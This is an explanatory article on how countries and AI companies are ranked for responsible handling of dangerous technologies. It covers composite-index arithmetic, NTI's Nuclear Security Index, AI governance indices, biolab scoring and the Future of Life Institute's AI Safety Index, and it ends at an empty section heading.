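# Ranking countries and companies by how responsibly they handle dangerous technologies

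## What a responsibility ranking measures and who uses one

A responsibility ranking orders countries or organisations by how well they manage the dangers of a technology they hold or build. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, ranks the 22 countries that hold a kilogram or more of weapons-usable nuclear material by what they do to secure it against theft. Other rankings cover how governments handle AI or pathogens, or how companies manage the risks of the advanced AI models they build. Institutes, consultancies and campaign groups make most of these rankings, though one discussed below was the work of a single person with a website.

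Here, "responsibility" means what a country or company does about the dangers under its control. It does not include legal liability or blame after an accident.

### Rankings that look similar

Power is easy to confuse with responsibility because the actors who hold dangerous technologies tend to be powerful. In 2025 a group of researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, which would measure power alone. They treat power as a relation between two parties, A and B, and describe it by the resources A can draw on, the means A has of using them, which parts of B's behaviour A can affect, how much A can change the likelihood of each action, and what either side loses in the process. The index has no scores yet. Its designers recommend choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.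 A technology company with a great deal of data, money and computing hardware could score very high on such an index and still rank anywhere for responsibility. A higher responsibility score is better by definition, but the index's designers do not want to eliminate power disparities, since governments, for example, should arguably have more power than companies to pass regulations.

Most AI league tables measure capability, such as how well a model writes code or solves mathematics problems. In a responsibility ranking, a stronger model earns its maker no credit by itself, but it does give the maker more to be responsible for.

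Exposure to risk is also different from responsibility. The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Index* covers 163 countries in its 2025/2026 edition, up from 118 in 2022, and combines 109 indicators in eight categories: governance, health, economics, gender equality, environment, education, business climate and a mixed group for demographics, technology and defence. Yemen, Afghanistan, Haiti, South Sudan and Sudan rank as most at risk, and Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Switzerland and Iceland as least. Yemen's position reflects its vulnerability to a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Similarly, the Forum counts heavy dependence on fossil fuels against the United States and Russia because it raises those countries' own exposure to environmental and economic shocks. A responsibility ranking would count it against them because their emissions harm everybody else.

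A ranking can also measure readiness for something that has not happened yet. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that artificial systems turn out to be sentient. A jurisdiction can earn the top mark in the policy category without building an AI model. Mexico has the highest mark in that category because of several AI bills since 2020 and a proposed constitutional amendment.

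In practice people mix these categories. In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Insights produced a sub-ranking of responsible AI use within a general ranking of governments' AI readiness, with indicators grouped under inclusivity, accountability, privacy and transparency. Biometric Update reported in *National ambitions = dodgy AI policy and deployment?* that, with one debatable exception, none of the top 15 countries had ambitions to dominate the world or even its own region. This could be because ambition makes governments careless, but the ordering is also compatible with the indicators having suited smaller states with strong privacy laws.

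### The parts of a composite index

Most responsibility rankings rest on a composite index, which is one number made by combining many measurements. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) adopt a definition from a European Commission note, in which the components have no common meaningful unit and there is no obvious way to weight them. This is why such numbers cause arguments. The usual manual for building an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, with the European Commission's research centre. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, lists ten steps, from choosing a theoretical framework to displaying the results. People usually argue about the arithmetic, which is in steps five and six.

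Each single measurement is an indicator. Normalisation puts indicators with different units on one scale, often by setting the worst plausible value at 0 and the best at 100:

normalised value = 100 × (value − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

A weight is the share of the final score that an indicator receives, and aggregation is the rule for combining the weighted values, most simply by adding them up. An invented company might look like this:

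| Indicator | Raw value | On a 0–100 scale | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has published a safety policy | yes | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Share of staff working on safety (worst 0%, best 10%) | 4% | 40 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Serious incidents in the year (worst 12, best 0) | 3 | 75 | 0.5 | 37.5 |

The company scores 69.5. A rival with no published policy, 8% of its staff on safety and the same three incidents scores 61.5. If a tenth of the total weight moves from the policy to staffing, the rival scores 69.5 and the company 63.5, although neither has done anything differently.

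Combining scores can also hide a bad result behind a good one. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine AI companies on how their models behave in tests. Google scores 97.2 on a test of direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm, the best result of the nine. It scores 24.6 on a second test, which uses requests for weapons help specific enough to be of practical use. Its mark for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the average of the two, 60.9. A reader who sees only the resulting B− can't tell that one of the two results was poor.

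Some index makers try to stop this with a penalty. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries and weights five dimensions equally. Its makers then take points off a country's final score if they find its government using AI systems they class as an unacceptable risk. They admit that serious violators may still score well.

Composite indexes are still worth using despite these problems, because they are far easier to read than a hundred separate columns. But the OECD warns that users misread them "easily and often" because the makers are not open enough about how they produce the numbers.

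### Inputs, processes and outcomes

The three lines of the invented example are also different kinds of measure. The share of staff working on safety is an input measure, which records what an organisation spends or whom it employs. The published policy is a process measure, which records what the organisation promises or does. Incidents are an outcome measure, which records harm.

Outcomes are closest to what people care about, but for the worst dangers they are nearly useless on their own. A country that has never lost any plutonium may be careful or lucky, and a few quiet years do little to show which. Incident counts can also mislead, because an organisation that looks hard for its own failures will find more of them. Inputs are easy to count but don't show whether the money was well spent. Makers of rankings therefore rely on process measures, which outsiders can often check against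 public documents. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, for instance, 17 of the 37 scored indicators concern AI policy, meaning government frameworks and government-led initiatives.

Tests of a product's behaviour fall somewhere between process and outcome. The *Open Pipeline and Dashboard* gives Anthropic 73.5 overall and Mistral 17.9, based on what the companies' models did when testers prompted them. These scores are firmer evidence than a promise in a policy, but they don't measure how many people were harmed.

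### Why there is no single index for all dangerous technologies

Nobody appears to have published a single responsibility index, or a formula for one, that covers nuclear material, pathogens, AI and other dangerous technologies together. The nearest attempts are each too narrow or too broad. *Towards an Index of Digital Responsibility* (Thelisson, Morin and Rochel, 2019) outlines a measure for companies and other economic actors, but it covers only digital technology. The Responsible Nations Index, which Adda247 describes in *Responsible Nations Index 2026* (2026), scores 154 countries on responsibility and ethical governance in general, without focusing on any particular technology.

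Two things probably explain the gap. The actors barely overlap, since governments hold the weapons-usable nuclear material in NTI's ranking, while the developers of the leading AI models are mostly companies. Weighting is also awkward within one field and much harder across several. Someone would have to decide, with no measurement to settle it, how many kilograms of badly guarded plutonium are as bad as one badly tested AI model.

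### Relative and absolute responsibility

A ranking shows who is better than whom, but not whether the best is good enough. The history of one small scorecard shows how easily readers confuse the two.

On 30 April 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced a website that listed actions AI companies could take to make extreme risks less likely and scored several companies against the list. The site had no funding or organisation behind it. In the forum discussion that followed, one supporter hoped it would become the default reference on whether AI companies behave responsibly, but warned that the scores only measured how responsible a company was compared with others racing to build very powerful AI. A company could rank first without being responsible in an absolute sense, and could still cause a catastrophe.

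Others doubted even the relative scores. One critic argued that the criteria focused too much on AI systems escaping human control and too little on other dangers, such as biological weapons, and that they gave points for voluntary promises, which are easy to break. The same critic thought the security scores seemed the wrong way round, since the big technology companies have had many more years of practice at protecting their assets than the start-ups. Another reader pointed out that a company which publishes its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could not meet some of the criteria, however sound its reasons for publishing. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was a flaw. These objections matter for the order of the companies as well as for their absolute scores, because a list of good actions that emphasises one kind of danger, or favours one kind of company, will bias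 the ranking in the same direction.

A rebuilt version followed in May 2025. Its results show that a company can rank first with a low score. On planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind the top score, 26% of the available credit, followed by Anthropic with 14%, Microsoft with 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek with 0%.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted to not feeling "great about the numbers" and called the site mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, the reply was that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but no one in the thread answered. A score of 100% would probably mean that a company had done everything on one well-informed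 person's list, which is worth knowing but doesn't show that the company is safe.

AI Lab Watch seems to be no longer active. Stein-Perlman's forum profile now lists it under "Previously" and gives research on donation opportunities as the current work. Stein-Perlman had already written in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that a widely noticed scorecard would need a credible organisation, expert scorers and a set process. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which relies on a panel of experts, comes closer to meeting those requirements.

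A ranking can include an absolute judgement if its makers set thresholds in advance. The United Kingdom comes first in *The Sentience Readiness Index* with 49 points out of 100, but it is labelled "Partially Prepared" because the next band starts at 60. No jurisdiction reaches that band, and the average score is 33. The thresholds are themselves a judgement and can be disputed. An assessor can also make an absolute judgement without numbers. After AI companies published safety policies for a British government summit in 2023, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* found none of them close to adequate but some "importantly better than others". A ranking alone would convey only the second finding.

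### Who uses these rankings, and for what

Whether the order alone is enough depends on the reader's decision. It can tell a job seeker a good deal about which of two AI companies to join, but less about whether to work for either. Much the same is true for a buyer, such as a hospital or ministry, that must choose a supplier of an AI system or go without. Investors want to know whether weak safety practice will cost them money later, and whether to sell or press the board for changes. The rank helps them a little, but the particular weakness behind it probably helps more.

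Governments both use rankings and are ranked themselves. A relative order is enough to help regulators decide whom to inspect first, but not whether to allow a dangerous activity at all. Ranked governments may find laws they have yet to pass listed in their detailed scores, and NTI publishes recommended actions for them alongside its rankings. In *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, Charles and colleagues (2022) think composite indexes have been useful for communicating with the public and informing policy, but warn that each one simplifies reality.

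Campaigners have to decide where to apply pressure. The supporter who warned about relative scores at the launch of AI Lab Watch liked the project because it helped with this. People worried about catastrophic AI risk were often accused of favouring Anthropic out of social loyalty. The supporter thought the accusation had some merit, since many of them could not say exactly how Anthropic differed from OpenAI. With a scorecard, they could point to concrete differences.

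The remaining users are the companies and governments on the list. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that its index is meant "to provide incentives for companies to improve". Tegmark's model is the university rankings in American magazines, which universities may not enjoy but which make them want to do better the following year. A company with a poor grade then has to choose whether to fix the weakness or only the indicator that records it.

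## Choosing what to count when ranking countries

To score a country's responsibility, researchers first have to define it as a list of things they can look up. The list determines much of the result, because conduct that isn't on it, good or bad, doesn't affect the score. NTI's Nuclear Security Index is one example. It has had seven editions since 2012, and its makers have explained most of their choices in print.

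### How the Nuclear Security Index began

NTI launched the index in January 2012, two months before a summit on nuclear security in Seoul. At the time, NTI saw no global consensus on which steps matter most for protecting weapons-usable material from theft, so its choice of indicators was partly an attempt to create a standard. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business belonging to the publisher of *The Economist*, gathered the data, and experts from a dozen countries helped decide what to include. Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-chair of NTI, suggested approaching the choice by imagining a nuclear terrorist attack on a large city and asking which steps people would wish they had taken.

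The first edition ranked 32 countries that held a kilogram or more of the material. Australia came first, followed by Hungary, the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Austria. The United Kingdom did best among the nuclear-armed states, in 10th place, and the United States came 13th.

Three of those top five, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Austria, were gone from the ranking two years later because they had removed all or most of their material. Four other countries had done the same, and three more followed by 2018. NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023) gives these removals as the reason the list shrank to 22. So the most responsible thing a country with a small stock can do may be to remove its material, which takes it out of the ranking. These exits also make ranks hard to compare over time. The departure of three top-five countries alone would have lifted the United States from 13th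 to at least 10th. Scores are safer to compare than ranks, because the researchers rescore earlier editions whenever they change the framework, using only the information that would have been available then.

### Why there are three rankings

A country with no weapons-usable material has none to guard, but thieves could still carry stolen plutonium across its territory. It may also have a power reactor that saboteurs could damage, releasing dangerous amounts of radiation. NTI treats these as separate responsibilities and ranks countries on each.

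| Ranking | Who is in it (2026) | What counts | Indicators (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: Secure Materials | 22 countries with 1 kg or more of weapons-usable material | Stocks and sites, security rules, international commitments, domestic law, political conditions | 21 |
| Theft: Support Global Efforts | 154 countries and areas with less than 1 kg or none | International commitments, domestic law, political conditions | 9 |
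| Sabotage: Protect Facilities | 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities | As for the 22 countries, but with sites counted instead of kilograms | 18 |

The word "areas" is there because of Taiwan, which regulates its own nuclear facilities. In 2023, 20 of the 22 countries with material also appeared in the sabotage ranking.

Weapons-usable material here means separated plutonium, the plutonium in unused mixed-oxide reactor fuel, and uranium enriched to 20% or more in the isotope uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts the amount needed for one explosive device at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A threshold of one kilogram therefore includes countries that hold far less than they would need for a bomb. A few states may have gram quantities in several places that total more than a kilogram, but NTI groups them with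 the states that have none because it has only public information.

The choice of which topics to cover matters as much as the threshold. The index doesn't directly address disarmament, smuggling, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries or the prevention of accidents. A government that builds more warheads will lose points only through side effects, such as a larger stock of plutonium. NTI has a good reason for these limits, since theft and sabotage are a big enough subject for one index, but they mean that a high score reflects a country's security work rather than its nuclear policy as a whole.

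### From a category to a question with an answer

The 2023 theft ranking for countries with material has five categories, divided into 21 indicators and then into 74 subindicators. The subindicators turn broad ideas into things a researcher can check. For example, the category "Security and Control Measures" includes an indicator for preventing insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by people with legitimate access. Its subindicators cover staff vetting, how often it happens, whether staff must report suspicious behaviour, surveillance, and programmes that teach staff about the danger.

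The concern behind that indicator is well founded. According to NTI (2026), insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. In 2014, sabotage at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium shut down a reactor and caused about €30 million of damage. A seven-year investigation confirmed that an insider was responsible but did not find enough evidence to charge anyone. Yet of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material, nuclear facilities or both, only 26 require employees to report suspicious activities.

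Only 12 of the 50 countries require a cybersecurity assessment every year. Sites in 33 countries hold joint exercises between their own guards and outside forces, such as the police, and 21 of those countries hold them annually. No country has added a requirement for joint exercises since 2023, and only Finland and Switzerland have made them annual since then.

The researchers framed subindicators as yes-or-no questions wherever they could, with each worth one point or none. A second team asking the same question should then reach the same answer, which is much less likely if everyone gives marks out of ten for "security culture". But a minimal rule earns the same point as a demanding one. NTI partly addresses this by using longer scales for some subindicators. For example, a country scores 3 for number of sites if it has a single site holding nuclear material, and 0 if it has 100 or more.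 The 2026 edition also gives extra credit to countries whose rules require regular testing of security plans.

The 2023 framework has an unusual cap on points for voluntary commitments. It lists nine, such as paying into the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund or hosting a training centre, each worth a point, but counts at most six, so a government can skip any three without losing points. The cap seems sensible because no government has a duty to make these commitments, and it keeps rich countries from gaining much by joining everything.

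Some indicators stop working when the world changes. One of the nine commitments was membership of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia set up in 2006 and which grew to 89 member countries. It paused after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States and Romania then started a successor, which 63 of the countries in the index have joined, but Russia, China and India have not. Membership used to be a fair sign of interest in preventing nuclear terrorism, but it now also reflects a government's position on the war.

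### Why stockpiles count

The quantity of material a country holds does not measure how carefully the country guards it. A regulator can order better locks but cannot shrink an arsenal that previous governments built over decades. According to NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), quantities and sites still made up 19% of a country's score in the 2023 theft ranking, compared with 27% for security and control measures.

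The quantity of material alone makes up 38% of the 19%, or about 7 points out of 100. The on-site physical protection indicator, which covers mandatory protection, security reviews, planning against a defined threat, and tests, makes up 20% of the 27%, or about 5 points. A country in the worst band for quantity therefore loses more points than a country with no rules on physical protection.

NTI argues that a larger stock is harder to manage and gives thieves more to steal, and that every extra site or shipment is another chance for a breach. This is right if the score is meant to measure how likely a country is to lose material, but less convincing if it is meant to measure how well a country behaves. Two governments with identical rules and guards will get different scores if one inherited a larger stock.

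The best defence of the indicator is that the ranking judges countries, not regulators, and a government can reduce its stock. Ten of the original 32 countries reduced theirs so far that they left the list. This defence works better for the indicator on trends in production and elimination than for the one on quantity, because the trends indicator scores governments on what they are doing now. The 2023 edition found that France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom had increased their stocks.

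In 2026 NTI went further in this direction by adding subindicators on whether a country has enrichment or reprocessing plants, whether it uses plutonium-based fuel in its reactors, and whether it sends spent fuel abroad for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from the used fuel. NTI considers the resulting risks "significant and unnecessary". A government that reprocesses fuel as part of its energy policy would accept that there is some risk but would probably dispute that it is unnecessary. By adding these subindicators, NTI has taken a side in that dispute, so readers who disagree have reason to give the score less weight.

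### Why political conditions count

The last category, "Risk Environment", covers political stability, the quality of government, corruption, and illegal activity by groups such as terrorists. In 2012 NTI called it "Societal Factors". Its subindicators include social unrest, orderly transfers of power and the quality of the bureaucracy. A country can lose points for the terrorist threat in neighbouring countries.

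A nuclear regulator cannot influence most of what this category measures. NTI includes it because it affects whether a country can put its rules into practice. A vetting requirement, for example, is less effective where an applicant can bribe the person doing the vetting. Including the category is reasonable because the index mostly scores written rules, and this roughly corrects for gaps in their enforcement.

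This correction is crude, though, and affects some countries more than others. In the 2023 ranking of countries without material, four of the nine indicators concern political conditions. A poor and unstable country could ratify every treaty and pass every law on the list and still score badly. Its score then partly reflects its government's circumstances, much like the Global Governance Forum's measure of exposure to catastrophe.

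NTI's downloadable model lets readers change the weights, including to zero, so anyone interested only in conduct can remove both the stockpiles and the political conditions and see which country ranks first. Few people who see the ranking in a newspaper headline will do this, but a ministry that thinks its country was ranked unfairly can, and others can use the model to check its complaint.

### Why the index relies on public information

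The best evidence would be details of the sites themselves, such as how thick the walls are and how alert the guards are. Governments keep such details secret for good reasons, and neither NTI nor its research partner inspects facilities, so the researchers rely on laws, regulations, government reports, academic work and news reports. They assume that a country with the right laws is more likely to have sound procedures at each site. This is plausible, but the researchers can't test it without the secret details.

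Using public sources lets others repeat the work and challenge a score. It also suits the aim of building confidence between countries, since rules can't reassure a neighbour that doesn't know about them. NTI argues on these grounds that countries that publish nothing deserve low scores.

Governments can correct errors before publication, but this check works least well for the countries where an error would matter most. For the 2023 edition, the researchers sent preliminary scores to 49 countries and areas and gave them three and a half months to reply. Twenty-six replied, including only ten of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United Kingdom replied.

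Israel and North Korea publish none of their nuclear security regulations, and little public information is available on Iran. Where the armed forces or a civil defence force guard the sites, the researchers used the sophistication of the country's military as a stand-in for what they couldn't observe. A capable army may well be good at keeping outsiders away from a building, but it is weak evidence of protection against dishonest employees, whom NTI considers the greater danger.

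Secrecy can also lower a country's score in two ways. Researchers may give no credit for a rule they can't find, and the framework has separate subindicators for publishing regulations, annual reports and declarations of material. A government that guards its plutonium well but tells nobody about it will look worse than it is. NTI would answer that it never asks for details that would help a thief, and that other countries publish their regulations without obvious harm.

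### The 2026 results

The main finding of the latest edition, published on 15 September 2026, was a "dramatic deterioration" in both Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material (NTI, 2026). Russia lost points mainly because it suspended international cooperation and produced more material. The United States had the largest drop in score between two editions of any country since the index began. It had also suspended cooperation, but the biggest cause was the declining independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that oversees civilian nuclear sites.

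The American loss of an independent regulator is a real change for the worse, because an agency that depends on politicians or on the industry may be slow to enforce expensive rules. NTI could see this change in public documents, but it doesn't show that any American site has become easier to rob. The size of the fall may also be partly due to the scoring. In the 2023 framework, the indicator for an independent regulator was a single yes-or-no question, so a country that went from yes to no would lose the whole indicator at once. If the 2026 edition kept that design, a gradual erosion of independence would have shown up as a sudden drop.

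NTI also found that stocks were growing in several countries, most of all in those that reprocess spent fuel. Stocks of highly enriched uranium rose in several countries, although the world total slowly shrank. NTI counts 47 countries still outside the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty obliging governments to protect civilian material. It also names 12 countries that are still improving their own security and helping others to do the same.

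The United Arab Emirates is among those that rose. *The National*, a newspaper based there, reported the country's fourth place in *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026). Yet NTI gives the UAE's only nuclear power plant, Barakah, as one of two examples of plants under military attack. The ranking assesses what a government does to protect its facilities, and a well-protected plant can still be attacked, so fourth place does not mean that Barakah is among the plants safest from harm.

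### Counting responsible AI

Nuclear security has the IAEA, a treaty and a fairly settled idea of what a well-run site looks like. AI has less of this, so anyone ranking countries on AI has more freedom to choose what to count.

Besides 17 indicators on policy, the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI has 5 on civil society and 15 on enabling conditions, the background circumstances that help or hinder responsible use. The number of indicators reflects how much effort the makers put into each area, but it doesn't determine the area's share of the final score, because they weight the index's five dimensions equally.

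A country gains credit on the civil society indicators when its universities and campaign groups do good work on AI, even if its government ignores them. That is fine for judging a whole society but less useful for putting pressure on a ministry. The enabling conditions have the same strength and weakness as NTI's political category. They help indicate whether a policy will work, but they favour countries that were already well governed before AI.

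The penalty for governments that use AI systems of unacceptable risk is the part of the index that comes closest to measuring what governments do. It is also the hardest part to apply evenly, because researchers can only penalise uses they know about. A free press will expose a government's face-recognition programme sooner than a censored one will, so a fairly open country may be penalised when a more secretive one is not. NTI deals with the same problem by giving countries lower scores for secrecy.

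The AGILE Index 2025, from a group of researchers in Beijing led by Yi Zeng, compares 40 countries on 43 indicators. It is based on a different principle, that the level of a country's governance should match the level of its AI development. On this view, a country with little AI doesn't need elaborate controls, but a country that builds the most powerful systems does.

The principle that governance should match AI development is appealing, and it changes which countries look responsible. Suppose one country scores 90 for AI development and 60 for governance, and another scores 20 and 30. The first country scores twice as high on governance, but its governance falls 30 points short of its development, while the second country has no shortfall. NTI's approach is partly similar, since a large stock of material lowers a country's score unless better security makes up for it.

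However, a country could satisfy a rule about matching by having no AI industry at all, which would be little evidence of how it would behave if it had one. The rule also leaves out danger that spreads beyond the country where the technology is developed. People in a country that develops no advanced AI may still use models from abroad, and the country may need rules for those models.

An offshoot of the AGILE Index narrows the subject to readiness for AI safety and includes a pillar on existential safety, the risk that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Most country rankings leave this out, and including it is an improvement for readers who worry about the worst outcomes. Indicators are hardest to find for this pillar because there are no past cases to count and few governments have laws on the subject. Assessors have to look at things like plans, institutions and official statements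 instead.

### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

Global BioLabs, a project of researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, maps the highest-containment laboratories, which work on the most dangerous pathogens, and scores the countries that host them. Like NTI's main ranking, it covers only countries that have something to guard. The Global Health Security Index assesses how well countries are prepared for epidemics, whether or not they host such laboratories.

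The project gives countries separate scores for biosafety (preventing accidents), biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse), and oversight of dual-use research (research that could help people do harm as well as good). Countries tend to score highest on biosafety and lowest on oversight of dual-use research. A single combined score would hide this difference, which matters because good ventilation and well-trained staff don't stop a laboratory from publishing a method for making a virus more contagious.

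These scores, too, measure national rules, and a country with excellent laws may still have a careless laboratory. Because the danger can start with a single infected worker, this limitation is more serious than it would be in a ranking of data protection, for example, where the average site matters more than the worst one.

### What a designer has to decide

Nearly all these rankings give more weight to written law than to practice, because outsiders can read a law. An index can get closer to practice by giving credit for accepting outside review. NTI's 2023 framework has a subindicator worth up to five points for missions by the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, in which the IAEA sends experts, at a government's invitation, to review its nuclear security. The visit is public, though the findings can stay secret. This seems to be one of the better ideas in the index, and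 a similar one could work for laboratories or AI developers. The score would have to depend on who does the reviewing and how much they are allowed to see, since it is easy to invite a friendly reviewer.

Deciding whether to count conduct at home or harm abroad is harder. Country rankings tend to measure what happens inside a country's borders, which can put the blame on the wrong country. In 2026 NTI began to map armed conflict by its distance from nuclear facilities. That makes the measure of risk more accurate, but a country can now lose points because an invader is fighting near its reactor. In the foreword to the 2023 edition, Ernest Moniz, NTI's chief executive, accused Russia's army of wilfully endangering nuclear plants in Ukraine. A ranking of responsibility should count that against Russia. NTI has taken a step towards this with new subindicators for whether a country has ratified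 Additional Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions, which restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, and whether it supports the IAEA's principles for nuclear safety in wartime, but these still measure promises. A more direct yes-or-no indicator would record whether a country had attacked or occupied a nuclear facility in the period covered, which researchers could determine from public sources.

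The penalty in the Global Index on Responsible AI applies only to AI systems that a government itself uses. It would not apply to a government that lets a company build a dangerous system and sell it to others, even though that could do more harm.

Anyone ranking countries must also decide how many technologies to cover. The Responsible Nations Index of January 2026, which is very broad, places Singapore first of 154 countries, the United States 22nd and China 42nd. Singapore may deserve its place, but its rank is no guide to how well it would guard a plutonium store, because in 2023 it held less than a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material, if any, and had none of the facilities in NTI's sabotage ranking. The positions of the United States and China are no more informative about AI, although companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. A country can treat its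 citizens well and keep its finances in order but still have no law on risky pathogen research.

A narrow index has the opposite weakness, since a government can look responsible by doing well on the one danger the index measures. Publishing several narrow scores side by side would avoid both problems, but it would leave no single winner to announce, which is probably one reason index makers seldom do it.

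## Gathering evidence and grading AI companies

Country rankings rely mostly on laws, while evidence about AI companies comes largely from documents the companies choose to publish. This evidence can be graded by a panel of experts using their own judgement, or scored with a rubric, where assessors apply fixed written criteria with set points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel, while three other recent assessments use rubrics.

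### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly by how capable their models were, according to a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced AI. Choosing by capability makes sense because the strongest models can probably do the most harm, but it also means a careless company can drop off the list by falling behind its competitors.

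The index has 37 indicators in six domains. One domain covers safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their AI models.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B− |
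| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company finds, measures and limits severe risks, and who decides | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping control of very powerful AI | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Technical openness, voluntary commitments, incident reports, lobbying | B+ |

The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow changes over time. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, are in the current harms domain.

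The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company policies, research papers, interviews with executives, news reports and model cards, which are documents companies publish about a model's abilities and tests. On 20 April they also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

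The staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets, which give a definition of each indicator, usually a reason for including it, and the facts found for each company. One indicator concerns system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. The sheet records that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own apps. It also notes, as a yes-or-no score could not, that the programmer Simon Willison found the descriptions of the model's tools missing from them. xAI publishes many of its prompts, and the other seven companies publish none.

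Seven reviewers received the sheets, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who leads the group behind the AGILE Index. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a letter grade in each domain. The sheets define the grades. In governance, for example, an A requires clear and enforceable accountability at all levels of the company, while an F means the company has no credible accountability framework. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

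The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so governance, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey | Has published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
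| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

Letter grades can make small differences in score look large. xAI fails because its score is below 0.7, the minimum for a D−. OpenAI is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute's report gives it a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

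The reviewers grade companies against a described standard, so the index shows how well they perform in absolute terms as well as relative to each other, and they perform poorly. No company scores above a D+ on existential safety, and the six outside the top three all fail that domain. Some reviewers doubted the main research methods as well as the companies' effort. One argued that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is not enough as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention".

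On its web page for the index, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Some would take more than modest effort, such as Anthropic reversing its retreat from a pledge to pause development and xAI building a substantial safety team.

### What the institute could not find out

The most serious limitation the institute lists in its report is that companies control what they disclose. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It therefore designed the indicators around topics where public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some important practices. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their model weights from theft, so the institute looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity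 risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, since a company may carefully test whether its model can help hackers and still have a badly defended network.

The Future of Life Institute also cannot verify individual claims by the companies, so it assumes that official reports are true. It calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

The current harms domain relies heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Chatbots may also contribute to self-harm or weaken people's ability to think for themselves, but these harms are hard to measure and to trace to one company. The institute thinks the domain probably understates the harm, and advises readers to treat good benchmark results as a minimum. Its reviewers also considered other evidence, and criticised xAI, which failed this domain, over reports that people had used its Grok model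 to make sexual images of minors.

The institute acknowledges that the reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. These problems matter most in comparisons between domains. Existential safety has the lowest grades, which may well be because the companies' plans are weak, but the reviewers who graded it may also be the harshest. Comparisons between companies within a domain are more reliable, because the same reviewers graded all nine companies.

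The individual grades would help to settle such questions, but the institute keeps them confidential. It doesn't explain why, although secrecy presumably makes it easier for reviewers to be frank about companies that may fund their field or hire their students. Without the individual grades, outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would largely solve this.

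### Scoring safety frameworks with a rubric

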